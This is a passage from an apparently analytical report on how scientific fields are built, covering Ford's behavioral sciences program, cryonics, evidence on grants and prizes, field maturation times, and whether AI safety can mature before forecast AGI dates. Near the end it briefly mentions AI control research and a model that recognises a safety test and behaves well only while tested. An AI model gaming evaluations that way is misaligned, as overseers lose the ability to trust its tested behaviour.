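The Soviet Union provides a rough comparison. Official writers there denounced cybernetics as a pseudoscience in the early 1950s, but the Academy of Sciences created a council for it in 1959, and an Institute of Cybernetics opened in Kyiv in 1962 and still exists. The subject was no less vague there than in America, so its survival suggests that a determined patron could have given it institutions in America as well. But much of the work in the Soviet institutes was what Americans called computer science, so the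 name may have survived better than Wiener's program did.

### Ford's new name for social science

In the late 1940s the Ford Foundation was about to become the largest foundation in the world and had to decide how to spend its money. A planning committee under the lawyer Rowan Gaither settled early on the social sciences, which the government was funding poorly. Pooley (2016) uses the foundation's archives in *A “Not Particularly Felicitous” Phrase* to reconstruct how the committee came to call them the "behavioral sciences."

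The psychologist Donald Marquis introduced the term "behavioral sciences" at Ford for two reasons. Some members of Congress confused social science with socialism, and he wanted to separate quantitative research from older work that he considered speculative. But nobody at Ford settled on a definition. The term sometimes meant all scientific study of human behavior, and sometimes only psychology, sociology and anthropology. The narrower meaning probably came from office politics, because other divisions of the foundation had already claimed economics and political science.

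Marquis had seen a similar project go wrong. In 1929 the Rockefeller Foundation gave Yale $4.5 million over ten years for an Institute of Human Relations that would unite the study of behavior. For the first five years the money went to separate departments, senior scholars showed little interest in working together, and the plan for joint research failed. Yale then put the psychologist Clark Hull and his circle, including Marquis, at the center of the institute. They worked on a unified theory for 15 years without agreeing on a name for it.

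Ford's first grants, in the summer of 1950, gave 13 universities between $100,000 and $300,000 each to develop behavioral research, though they had not applied for the money. A year later the foundation guessed that they had spent at least a quarter of it on something else. The University of California, Berkeley, left its $300,000 almost untouched for eight years.

Bernard Berelson, a specialist in mass communication, joined the foundation in 1951 to run the program. Empire ADC's *Ford Foundation records, Behavioral Sciences Division, Office Files of Bernard Berelson, 1951-1966* gives its goals as increasing scientific knowledge of human behavior and helping people to apply it. Berelson and his advisers favored teams from several disciplines, quantitative methods and general theories. These were some of the larger grants:

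| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| Unsolicited grants for behavioral research, 1950 | $3 million |
| Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, near Stanford | $10.35 million |
| University presses, to publish more books in the humanities and social sciences | $1.725 million |
| A center at MIT for research on international communication, including psychological warfare | $875,000 |

The total value of the program's grants is uncertain. The archive guide counts 218 grants worth nearly $24 million, and Hauptmann (2009), in *The Constitution of Behavioralism*, gives about the same figure. Pooley gives almost $42 million, citing a 1961 internal report. The two figures probably cover different sets of grants. Adding the $3 million granted in 1950, before the division existed, would not close the gap.

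The Stanford center opened in 1954 and was easily the largest expense. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton had proposed an institute to train advanced graduate students and junior scholars, but Simon and others blocked this. The center instead gave researchers from many disciplines time away from their universities. Berelson had wanted "a seminal spearhead of new developments" and complained that the center became a retreat. The fellows appreciated the time, and many enjoyed talking to people from other fields, but they then returned to their old departments. The Russell Sage summer camps cost far less and recruited people who were still choosing what to work on.

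The program did pay for some training, including a 1953 summer institute in mathematics for social scientists. The institute required only one semester of college mathematics, which shows how few social scientists knew much of it. The organizers hoped that mathematics would become a common language for the disciplines.

Berelson also found it hard to fund people who didn't belong to a discipline. In 1957 he sent Mead a list of "great men" in anthropology whom he might support. Mead found it too orthodox and, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, proposed others who worked in hospitals, museums and neighboring fields. One was Bateson, who had attended the Macy conferences with Mead and now worked for the Veterans Administration. Berelson replied that "it is always easier to handle such names within recognized disciplines". University departments had even less reason to hire such people,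 since they weren't trying to combine disciplines as his program was.

### Why the trustees ended it

Ford's leaders disagreed about the program from the start. The foundation's first president, Paul Hoffman, called the behavioral sciences a good field in which to "waste millions and get nothing". Robert Hutchins, an associate director, called them "utter nonsense" and asked the foundation to record that he had nothing to do with hiring Berelson. Both had left by 1953, when Gaither became president, so their opposition can't directly explain why the program closed four years later.

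Political attacks lasted longer. In 1954 a House committee investigated tax-exempt foundations, and its hearings named Berelson among Ford's "dubious" staff because he had once served on a University of Chicago committee that welcomed a pro-Soviet English clergyman. The new name had not protected the program from charges of socialism, and it gave conservatives another complaint, that Ford was promoting amoral science. The trustees also grew nervous about particular subjects. Berelson's staff organized a conference on school desegregation but could not turn it into a program the trustees would accept. His proposals for research on race in the South also failed.

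Some trustees considered the Ford program's work soft and unscientific, and its supporters had few results to cite in response. Berelson himself called the universities' reports on their behavioral research a failure. He also paid leading scholars to write inventories of what their fields had established, but "none of them came off".

The trustees probably closed the program in 1957, when these complaints were already several years old, because Gaither had recently given up the presidency. He had protected the program since it was a plan on paper. Berelson said in 1972 that he didn't know the reason and doubted that anyone did, but he had heard that the trustees made closing it a condition of hiring the next president, Henry Heald. This account is secondhand and comes from a man who had lost his program, but it fits the order of events. If it is true, a program with tens of millions of dollars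 had depended on one executive.

Berelson also blamed his own methods, admitting that Ford had tried to tell universities how to reform themselves and "got a lot of people sore". *Carnegie, Ford, and the Rapid Rise of Behavioral Approaches* (Hauptmann, 2018) describes how the Carnegie Corporation supported the same kind of research more quietly in the 1940s. Carnegie worked through the Social Science Research Council, an existing body of scholars, and kept its own role hidden, even though its officers sometimes directed projects from start to finish. Hauptmann thinks both strategies succeeded in the universities, so Ford's bluntness may have done more harm to the program than to the research it supported.

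### What outlived the grants

Berelson had time to make one last large round of grants, which kept many projects going for a few more years. The Stanford center is still open. It had its own endowment, which the trustees could not have taken back in 1957 even if they had wanted to.

The name "behavioral science" also survived. Pooley searched a large archive of academic journals and found fewer than 15 articles that used the term or its plural in the five years after the war, almost 125 in the next five, 1,130 in the second half of the 1950s, and more than 4,500 between 1965 and 1969. The archive's growth over this period accounts for some of the increase, but the sudden rise after 1952 fits Ford's program much better than it fits any of the term's earlier users.

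Hauptmann considers the program's influence on political science profound, although Berelson's staff thought the discipline less scientific than psychology or sociology and seldom gave it large grants. Behavioralists used surveys and statistics to study voters and public opinion, while many of their colleagues studied constitutions and the history of institutions. Ford's money made university administrators value them. At Stanford, the provost tried to impose his own candidate for a post in political theory, and by the mid-1960s the department had hired several prominent behavioralists. Marquis recalled using part of a Ford grant to stop the University of Michigan from firing a young political scientist, who later ran the department.

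Some political scientists had studied behavior in this way since the 1920s, and Carnegie and Rockefeller also funded such work, so Ford probably sped up a change already under way. The unified science that Marquis had wanted never developed. In the early 1960s funders began to favor research within single disciplines again. Later in the decade, revelations that the military and the CIA had secretly paid for social research damaged the movement's reputation. In a 1972 interview, Marquis no longer defended his early faith in the scientific approach and said he would now include history and policy.

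### Cryonics and its neighbors

Cryonics never had a patron like Ford, and its problems began with scientists in a neighboring field, cryobiology, which studies what cold does to living tissue. Advocates of cryonics were dismissive of cryobiologists and went to the popular press before they had done much technical work. Muehlhauser thinks the publicity annoyed cryobiologists partly because some of them wrongly assumed it had brought in a lot of money.

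The cryobiologists' response was an unusually harsh case of boundary work. A history by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, who may well be biased, says they called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists also threatened to boycott the only company that made suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own, and they asked California's funeral regulators to investigate the cryonicists and shut them down. Companies preserved only about 250 people in the half century to the mid-2010s.

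Muehlhauser warns that doubts about whether anyone could ever revive these people may alone explain the slow growth. Molecular nanotechnology also had early publicity, rudeness and doubtful feasibility, so comparing the two fields can't show which of the three mattered.

Rudeness and publicity probably do the most harm to people who have neither secure university posts nor arguments that readers can check. The early law and economics scholars had both. Douglas Baird recalled that they would spend six weeks on family law and then publish articles saying that everyone in the subject was completely wrong, yet they flourished. Wiener also had both, and he wrote for the general public early on without being expelled from mathematics. Cryonicists could not show anyone a revived patient.

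### When the ideas leave and the field doesn't follow

Cybernetics looks much less like a failure when judged by the influence of its ideas. Asaro's *An historical essay on cybernetics* traces that influence on ergonomics, human-computer interaction, cognitive science and AI. According to an article from IEEE EMBS, an engineering society for medicine and biology, cybernetics also played a key part in the rise of bioengineering, which now has almost 100 accredited degree programs in the United States. McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described networks of simplified neurons in 1943, and the neural networks that now dominate AI descend from that work. Auerbach argues that the cyberneticians had the better philosophy of mind, even though their rivals in AI seemed to be making more progress in the 1960s.

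Some of this credit is too generous. Telephone engineers had worked out much of the mathematics of feedback by the 1930s, so control engineering would have had it without Wiener. Neural networks also needed far faster computers and decades of work by people who did not call themselves cyberneticians. But the Macy conferences were cheap compared with a university center, and they introduced ideas about feedback and information to anthropologists and psychiatrists who would otherwise have met them much later, if at all.

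Whether dispersal counts as failure depends on what the patron wanted. Carnegie's officers wanted social scientists to use better methods, and cared little whether they did so in a new department or an old one. Berelson wanted a new science, and by that standard he was right to be disappointed.

Dispersing a field into existing disciplines works badly for questions that none of them has a reason to take up. In his popular 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener worried about what automatic machines would do to the workers they replaced. Engineers could adopt his ideas about feedback without sharing that worry, and most did.

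## How can anyone tell whether the funding made the difference?

The Ford Foundation paid for a research center, a summer institute and hundreds of grants, but didn't get the new science it wanted. Patrons of successful fields had paid for much the same things. So case histories are a poor guide to which kinds of funding work, unless someone also counts the failures and asks what would have happened without the money.

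Some economists have produced better evidence by comparing scientists who received a kind of support with similar scientists who did not. They find that money can change what scientists work on, but that large changes are expensive. Nearly all of these studies are about grants to people who already have laboratories. The evidence on most ways of building a field's institutions, such as centers, chairs and journals, is still anecdotal.

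### Three ways to be misled

Survivorship bias is the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a historian studies ten fields that succeeded and finds that eight of them ran summer schools. Summer schools now look close to essential. Then the historian tracks down 20 fields that failed, and finds that 16 of those ran summer schools too:

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran a summer school | 8 | 16 | 8 of 24, or one third |
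| Did not | 2 | 4 | 2 of 6, or one third |

Fields with a summer school did no better than fields without one. If only 4 of the 20 failures had run summer schools, the success rates would be 8 of 12 with a summer school and 2 of 18 without, and the historian would have a difference to explain. In practice, data on the failures is very hard to find, because a field that never formed usually has no society or archive, and often has no name.

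Even a complete table could mislead, because patrons don't choose fields at random. Warren Weaver, for example, preferred fields that already looked promising. *Keeping Pace with the Frontier* (Murdick and Klavans, 2026) cites a government study of 79 program managers at seven American agencies, who found new research directions mainly through conferences, reading, workshops and their peers. An area that people are already excited about is likely to come up in all of these, and might well have grown without a grant. The bias can also run the other way. Hartford chose geriatrics partly because the field was too small, and a patron who takes on neglected subjects may look less effective than it is.

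The third problem is that insiders wrote some of the history, including George Beadle's count of Nobel laureates and the main memoir of Francis Schmitt's neuroscience program. They know things that nobody else does, but they have little reason to look for rival explanations. The challenge to the Rockefeller Foundation's credit for molecular biology came from Pnina Abir-Am, a historian with no stake in the foundation's program. Grant files can't correct this bias, because they don't show whether another patron would have funded the same work.

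### The price of a new topic

NIH lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also issues calls for research on topics it has chosen. Myers (2020, *The Elasticity of Science*) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change the direction of their research. He measured how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier work and looked at who applied.

Whether scientists applied depended far more on how similar their work was to a funding call than on money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applying that being at the 80th percentile had. An earlier version of Myers's paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a funder had to offer four times as much money, or about $1 million more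 a year, to move a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small change of topic.

In the published version, Myers also estimated how productive the grants were, and found that targeted calls may attract more productive scientists, which could more than make up for the extra cost. But he measured who applied for a grant, and a scientist who applies once for the money may go back to the old topic when it runs out.

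*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) recommends funding people who are already close to the subject, because its results suggest that researchers who move away from subjects they know may do less influential work. A funder of an established field can easily follow this advice, but a new field may have only a handful of such people.

Students may face a smaller penalty for changing fields, since they have less to give up, but they may not avoid it entirely. Grove reports in *Scientists face ‘pivot penalty’ for changing research focus* that work far from a researcher's earlier subject tends to do worse at every career stage, "including very early in the career". Students could still be the better investment if a patron can increase the number of scientists instead of moving existing ones between fields. Dugoua (2025) points out in *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists*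 that economic models often rule this out by assuming a fixed supply of researchers.

### Were the applicants already on their way?

Two studies from 2026 follow what scientists published after a call, and together they raise an awkward possibility for funders.

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who won American energy grants with similar scientists who didn't. After the award, the winners' papers moved closer to the topic of the grant than the other group's did. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy agency modeled on DARPA that tries to attract newcomers, and smaller for general calls from the National Science Foundation.

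In *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, Mancuso and Broström (2026) also compared winners with rejected applicants, using grant calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research. Applicants moved toward the topic of a call more than similar scientists who never applied, as expected from the American results. But the rejected applicants moved at about the same rate as the winners.

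One explanation is that the call for proposals itself changed what people studied. Writing a proposal takes months of reading and finding collaborators, and someone who has done that may carry on without the grant. In that case a call is a cheap way to redirect researchers, because it also influences people the patron never pays. The other explanation is that the applicants were already moving toward the topic, and the foundation had offered to fund work they would have done anyway. Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have settled which is right. On either explanation, winning the money made little difference to what people studied, although it may have let them do more of it.

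A larger test began in 2004, when California committed $3 billion over ten years to stem cell research. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* compares California with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble it before the policy. California produced 20% more stem cell papers than this comparison, with little sign of change in their average quality. The state was responding to federal restrictions on stem cell funding, so it's less likely that it was simply backing a field that was already growing there. But some of the extra papers may have come from scientists who moved there from other states, so the gain for the field as a whole could be smaller.

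Studies that track topics through the wording of papers may overstate how far researchers moved toward a funder's topic, because some researchers may have changed only their vocabulary. *Science under Threat?* (2026) examines what happened when the American government discouraged certain words in grant documents. Economists at universities that relied heavily on federal money used the listed environmental words less, but they seem to have kept studying the environment. If scientists will drop a word to avoid trouble, they will probably also adopt one to win a grant, as some chemists did with "nano".

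### Patience and freedom

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) provides the best-known evidence for patient funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, supports selected biologists for long terms, lets them change their plans and tolerates early failure. By contrast, grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually last three to five years, have more specific aims, and stop at once if the agency doesn't renew them.

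The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. It compared them with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, and with 92 holders of MERIT awards, which NIH gives to highly promising projects. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison scientists whose records most resembled those of the HHMI group, and compared how each group's work changed over time. The HHMI scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and they more often took up subjects new to them.

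The science policy blog Nintil calls the effect huge and "perhaps too good to be true". HHMI's selectors may have seen promise that doesn't appear in a publication record, which weighting can't correct for. It's also unclear whether the method would work outside a small elite, a doubt Azoulay shares.

People might also cite HHMI scientists more because of the honor. Azoulay tested this separately by looking at papers that scientists had published *before* HHMI appointed them, since prestige should help those papers too. The boost was small and soon faded. So prestige probably explains little of the difference, and the remaining explanations are the terms of the funding and the skill of the selectors. Longer grants may not be enough on their own. When researchers asked American professors about hypothetical grants, a longer grant made only those with tenure more willing to take risks.

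### When a star dies

A patron who builds a field around one outstanding scientist may also discourage others from entering it. This is normally hard to study because leading scientists tend to choose active subjects. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) addressed this problem by studying leading scientists who died early, since the timing of such deaths usually has nothing to do with the state of a subfield.

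"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examined the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After a scientist's death, their collaborators published much less in the subfield. People who had never worked with the scientist published 8.6% more there on average, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these authors were new to the subfield. Outsiders came in mainly where the remaining scientists were not too hostile to new ideas and did not tightly control money and positions.

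These were established subfields with plenty of people waiting to get in. A young field has few such people, so losing someone like Max Delbrück in 1945 would more likely have ended the phage group than made room for newcomers. The finding is a better argument for caution later, when a founder's students hold most of the professorships and review most of the grant applications.

### Prizes

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, matched each topic whose researchers had won a prize with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and new entrants. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers and 37% more new entrants than their matches. Almost half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time.

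The matching is careful, but Jin and colleagues present the result as a correlation. A prize committee may recognize a breakthrough before its effects appear in the publication counts, so the breakthrough could cause both the prize and the growth. Jin and colleagues also found that differences in NIH funding didn't explain why prizewinning topics grew faster. But 76% of the matched topics in that part of the study had NIH money as well, so the finding doesn't show that funding has no effect.

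### Can anyone see a new topic coming?

In *Identifying emerging topics in science and technology*, Small, Boyack and Klavans (2014) started from the topics instead of the funders. They used citation patterns to pick the 25 fastest-emerging topics in each year from 2007 to 2010, 71 in all without repeats, and read about how each had begun.

Their workshop slides, *Validating emerging topics in science and technology* (2013), attribute about 60% of the topics to a scientific discovery and 40% to a technological innovation. An outside event also played a part in about 56%. The most common kind was a government action, with 11 topics, followed by software releases and technical standards, with seven each. Not all the government actions were grants. Research on wireless sensor networks grew rapidly after DARPA funded it, but one topic on heart failure followed a safety alert about a diabetes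 drug. Because the method starts from topics that did emerge, a patron can't use it to learn how many discoveries or grants led to no new topic.

If a field's growth is predictable, a program officer could fund it early and take credit for growth that would have happened anyway. In *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020) tested how predictable growth is. They sorted tens of millions of papers into about 100,000 small research communities and forecast which would grow by roughly 10% a year over the next three years. They based the forecasts on simple signs, such as whether a community was at its peak and whether its papers cited recent work.

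They borrowed their measure of accuracy from storm forecasting:

score = correct forecasts / (correct forecasts + false alarms + missed cases)

Suppose 100 communities are going to grow quickly, and a forecaster names 150, of which 50 are right. That makes 100 false alarms and 50 misses. The score is the number of correct forecasts divided by the total of correct forecasts, false alarms and misses, which is 50/200, or 25%. The method reached its target of 25% in six of nine broad areas of science. In computing, 43% of one version's forecasts were right, and it caught 65% of the fast-growing communities. But in a group of subjects that included law, economics and political science, only 20% of its forecasts were right.

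The forecasts passed the test only after Klavans and colleagues left out communities with fewer than 20 papers a year, the ones a field-builder would most like to know about. The researchers also expected the method to work poorly more than five years ahead. Forecasting has since improved. Murdick and Klavans can now explain about 70% of the variation in how often a community's papers will be cited, but they still can't pick out individual breakthroughs.

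Because forecasts of an area's growth are moderately accurate, some of the growth after a grant was predictable beforehand, and patrons may have picked areas that were already likely to grow. It would be fairer to judge patrons by comparing the areas they funded with unfunded areas that had the same forecast.

### Grading the levers

In the table below, "experimental" means that chance decided who got the support, "comparative" means that researchers compared recipients with similar people or places, and "anecdotal" means case histories and testimony.

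| Lever | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for proposals | Applicants move toward the topic, but so do rejected ones (Myers, Popp and colleagues, Mancuso and Broström) | Comparative |
| Large regional program | 20% more stem cell papers in California | Comparative, from one case |
| Long, flexible grants | HHMI scientists against matched peers | Comparative |
| Prizes | Faster growth than in matched topics | Comparative, with cause uncertain |
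| Summer schools | A two-week course changed how judges ruled; fields' own schools rely on praise from organizers and alumni | Comparative for judges, anecdotal for fields |
| Fellowships | Nearly half of Henry Manne's fellows got academic jobs, with no comparison group | Anecdotal |
| Workshops | Successful fields' co-author networks merge, but nobody has shown that workshops cause this | Anecdotal |
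| Centers and chairs | Histories of bioethics, computing and quantum information | Anecdotal |
| Instruments | Histories of the ultracentrifuge and shared chip production | Anecdotal |
| Journals and societies | Present in most successes, and in the older behavioral economics that had little influence | Anecdotal |
| Government commissions | Histories of bioethics and climate science | Anecdotal |

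None of these levers gets the top grade. A low grade reflects weak evidence, and the lever may still work very well. Economists can compare thousands of NIH grants, but a field may get only one founding center. The comparative studies mostly count papers and citations over a few years, so they have not shown that even the better-supported levers can make a field last.

Funders could improve the evidence by making some of their decisions at random. IFP, an American think tank, wants science agencies to have units that run randomized experiments on the agencies' own funding, and Britain set up a Metascience Unit in 2024. Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction*. The paper proposes a trial that would compare ordinary grants with grants that let researchers change direction as their work develops.

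A summer school would be an easy place to start. If it had twice as many good applicants as places, the organizers could admit people by lottery and compare what the two groups were working on ten years later. This would be slow, because the behavioral economics camps admitted only about 30 people every other year. At that rate, it would take five camps over eight years to get 150 people in each group, and another decade to follow up with the last of them.

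## How long do fields take to mature, and does AI safety have that long?

An organizer who began the summer-school lottery today would wait about 18 years for the result. New technology fields have often taken about that long to become secure. Several prominent forecasters expect AI to match human experts much sooner.

AI safety may already be fairly secure as a field, but a secure field can still be decades from solving its main problem. The forecasts therefore matter mostly for deciding which kinds of field-building can still help in time.

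### Ten technology fields

Snodin and Kinniment studied ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology: AI up to its first slump in the 1970s, fusion power, quantum computing, RNA vaccines, solid-state batteries, genetic circuits, DNA nanotechnology, clean meat (meat grown from cells), Drexler's version of nanotechnology, and a program to repair the damage of aging.

They chose two dates for each field. The origin year is when someone first works on the technology deliberately, so just having the idea doesn't count. The establishment year is when the field can attract money and experts without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. *Overview*, their guide to the data, describes an established field as "less likely to suddenly disappear".

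Eight of the ten fields reached that point, taking a median of 18 years. Genetic circuits were the fastest at 5 years, and clean meat was the slowest at 63. The other six took 16, 16, 17, 19, 26 and 26 years.

That median leaves out Drexler's nanotechnology and the aging program, which were still not established after 31 and 40 years. Including them raises the median to 22.5 years, since the middle two of the ten times are 19 and 26. Nobody knows how long the two unfinished fields will take, if they ever succeed, but this doesn't affect the median because both have already taken longer than 26 years.

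Snodin also estimates an average of 31 years, using a method medical researchers apply to patients who are still alive when a trial ends. This figure depends heavily on clean meat, because the calculation in effect assumes that the two unfinished fields will also take 63 years, the longest of any completed case.

Snodin and Kinniment preferred large, ambitious fields with good records, so their ten fields are not a random sample. They usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field and often had to guess the year it was established. They dropped reusable spaceflight because most of the work happened outside universities. Much AI safety research also happens outside universities, so their results may not apply to it very well.

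They also recorded whether each of 29 conditions held in each year. One condition was funding of at least $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources willing to risk failure. All eight established fields had this funding before they became established, some for more than ten years. The two unestablished fields had also had it for at least a decade, so money on that scale was clearly not enough. Both of these fields lacked early prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, whereas the eight established fields had prototypes and no such opposition when they became established. Two failures are too few to prove that these conditions matter, especially since Snodin and Kinniment may have picked those two fields partly because they were so ambitious.

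### Is AI safety already established?

The answer depends partly on when AI safety began. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute dates from 2000, though its founders at first wanted to speed up advanced AI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared in 2016. Adding the three estimates from the ten fields gives these dates:

| Origin year | After 18 years | After 22.5 years | After 31 years |
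|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2018 | 2022–23 | 2031 |
| 2005 | 2023 | 2027–28 | 2036 |
| 2016 | 2034 | 2038–39 | 2047 |

A range from 2018 to 2047 is too wide to answer the question, so it is better to look at the field's current state. Snodin and Kinniment expect an established field to have steady funding from varied sources, many groups applying for that funding, and a clear identity. AI safety has many groups, but one donor still supplies much of its philanthropic money.

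Most AI safety research at the three main machine-learning conferences would probably continue if the field's main donor left. In 2019 these conferences accepted nine safety papers, and five had a visible link to a known safety organization or funder. In 2026, only 150 of 954 had such a link. The count missed some links, but probably too few to change the conclusion.

But many of these papers are about interpreting or training models, which companies want to do anyway. Only 9 of the 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026 were mainly about control, the study of precautions that should work even if a model is trying to evade them. The commercially useful parts of AI safety look established, but some of the work aimed most directly at preventing catastrophe could still disappear. A reader of Snodin's report raised the related concern that an industry could keep a field well funded to influence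 it, for example to avoid regulation.

It is also hard to predict when an established field will produce practical results. Fusion research became established decades ago, but no commercial power station runs on fusion yet.

### How many people work on it?

The number of people working on AI safety has grown fast from a very small start. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, reports a few dozen people working full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated about 400 people, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 200 and 1,000.

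The most detailed tally adds up the staff of more than 100 organizations and comes to about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar subjects. The corresponding total for 2022 was 400.

An increase from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, but some of it comes from a longer list of organizations. In the 2025 data, technical staff grew by an average of 21% a year from 2010. The tally also leaves out many university and company researchers who don't call their work AI safety. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* gives a broader estimate of "only a few thousand people" working on the most important challenges from AI.

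If *g* is the yearly growth rate, a simple projection is:

FTEs in year *t* = 1,100 × (1 + *g*)^(*t* − 2025)

If the field grew 21% a year, it would have about 1,600 FTEs in 2027 and 2,900 in 2030. At 40% a year, it would have about 2,200 in 2027 and 5,900 in 2030.

In spring 2026, people studying hiring in AI safety were still looking for a reliable count of how many people worked in the field. They expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish AI safety fellowships that year, about twice the number who worked in the field in 2025. Many of these graduates are early in their careers, and organizations are short of senior researchers to supervise them, so the number of people could grow faster than the amount of good research.

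Conference papers suggest that AI safety kept growing. Safety research made up 0.3% of the papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences in 2019, and 8.3% at the two counted so far for 2026. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the exact shares are uncertain, but sorting errors are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

### What forecasters expected in late 2026

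These are some of the forecasts that were current in late 2026:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028, up from 50% in an earlier interview |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
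| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Demis Hassabis, founder of Google DeepMind | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Within two to three years |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

The forecasts are for quite different events. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, which covers the earlier interview, explains that by "minimal AGI" Legg means an AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Legg expected full AGI, which could also match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. The newer figure of 65% is provisional and comes from Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Hassabis's forecast, reported in Kanchwala's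 *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), is for human-level ability across a broad range of tasks.

Kokotajlo and Erdil were at least arguing about the same event, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI rapidly improves AI. Patel reports that they agreed on more than expected, including that even a 20% chance demands a serious plan (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Patel's forecast comes from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Christiano's comes from Patel's summary, quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

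Legg and Hassabis work for a company that benefits from excitement about AI, which is a reason for some skepticism. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored earlier predictions against 18 months of progress and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world events, were among the furthest off, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. This makes the short timelines harder to dismiss, although predicting AI's progress over 18 months is easier than predicting when it will surpass every human expert.

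### The argument that history is too slow

Some people in AI safety doubt that anyone can speed up a field enough to meet these dates. They argue that the first researchers in a demanding subject have such compelling ideas that young people mostly follow them. Serious criticism has to wait 20 to 30 years for the next generation, so the subject needs at least 30 to 40 years to settle into steady, cumulative work. In one version of this argument, AI alignment, the part of the field that tries to give AI the right goals, was 10 to 15 years old and needed another 25 to 35. But a field of that age would reach 30 to 40 years in another 15 to 30, which is still too late for most of the forecasts above.

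A related worry is that adding researchers doesn't help much if each new leader starts a separate line of work, or if each step has to wait for the one before. Suppose a share *s* of the work has to happen in order and people can divide up the rest. With *n* times as many researchers:

time needed = original time × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

If half the work in a 30-year program has to be done in sequence, four times as many researchers would finish it in about 19 years, and no number of researchers could finish it in less than 15. Nobody seems to have measured how much of AI safety research has to be done in sequence.

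Becoming established is easier than becoming mature, so the ten-field study doesn't refute the 30-to-40-year estimate. A better reply to the estimate is that young fields can produce useful results. Watson and Crick published the structure of DNA six years before molecular biology had its own journal. Shor found a way to correct quantum errors soon after his factoring algorithm, and Charney's group made a good estimate of global warming when climate change was still a small research topic.

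Those researchers had fairly precise questions, and some could build on a good deal of older science. If a few reliable tests and safeguards are enough to keep advanced AI under control, a young field might be able to develop them. The slower estimate is more worrying if safety requires a full theory of how minds acquire goals.

### Crash programs

Governments have sometimes moved scientists to urgent problems within months. In June 1940 President Roosevelt approved a defense research committee led by the engineer Vannevar Bush. A year later it became part of the new Office of Scientific Research and Development, which spent roughly half a billion dollars, mostly through contracts with universities and companies.

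Physicists at MIT started work on microwave radar in November 1940 and were picking up echoes from buildings across the river by early January. Their laboratory grew to almost 4,000 people. Work on the proximity fuze, which explodes a shell when it gets near its target, also began in 1940, and the fuze brought down its first aircraft in January 1943. The office also helped expand penicillin production. In early 1942 the United States had enough penicillin for only a few patients, but by the Normandy landings in June 1944 the Allies had enough for their wounded.

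The Covid pandemic led to a similar effort in 2020. The first volunteer received an RNA vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, and regulators authorized vaccines before the end of the year.

These programs were fast because much of the slow work was already done. British scientists had given the Americans the magnetron, a device that produced strong short-wave pulses for radar, and Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928. Research on RNA treatments began in the early 1990s but stalled because of deadly side effects in animals. According to Snodin and Kinniment, two scientists spent about a decade on a solution.

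A crash program for AI safety could draw on many machine-learning researchers. A government or a large AI company could reassign some of them quickly, but a foundation would have to persuade them to change subjects, which Myers's study of NIH grants suggests is expensive. Recognizing success would be harder than finding researchers. A gunner could see whether a shell had brought down a plane, but a safety test could mislead researchers, because a model that recognizes the test may behave well only while being tested.

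The MIT laboratory closed at the end of 1945. It had done its job without becoming a permanent field, so a patron who only wants to get through the next few years may not need departments and journals either.

### Leaving the work to AI

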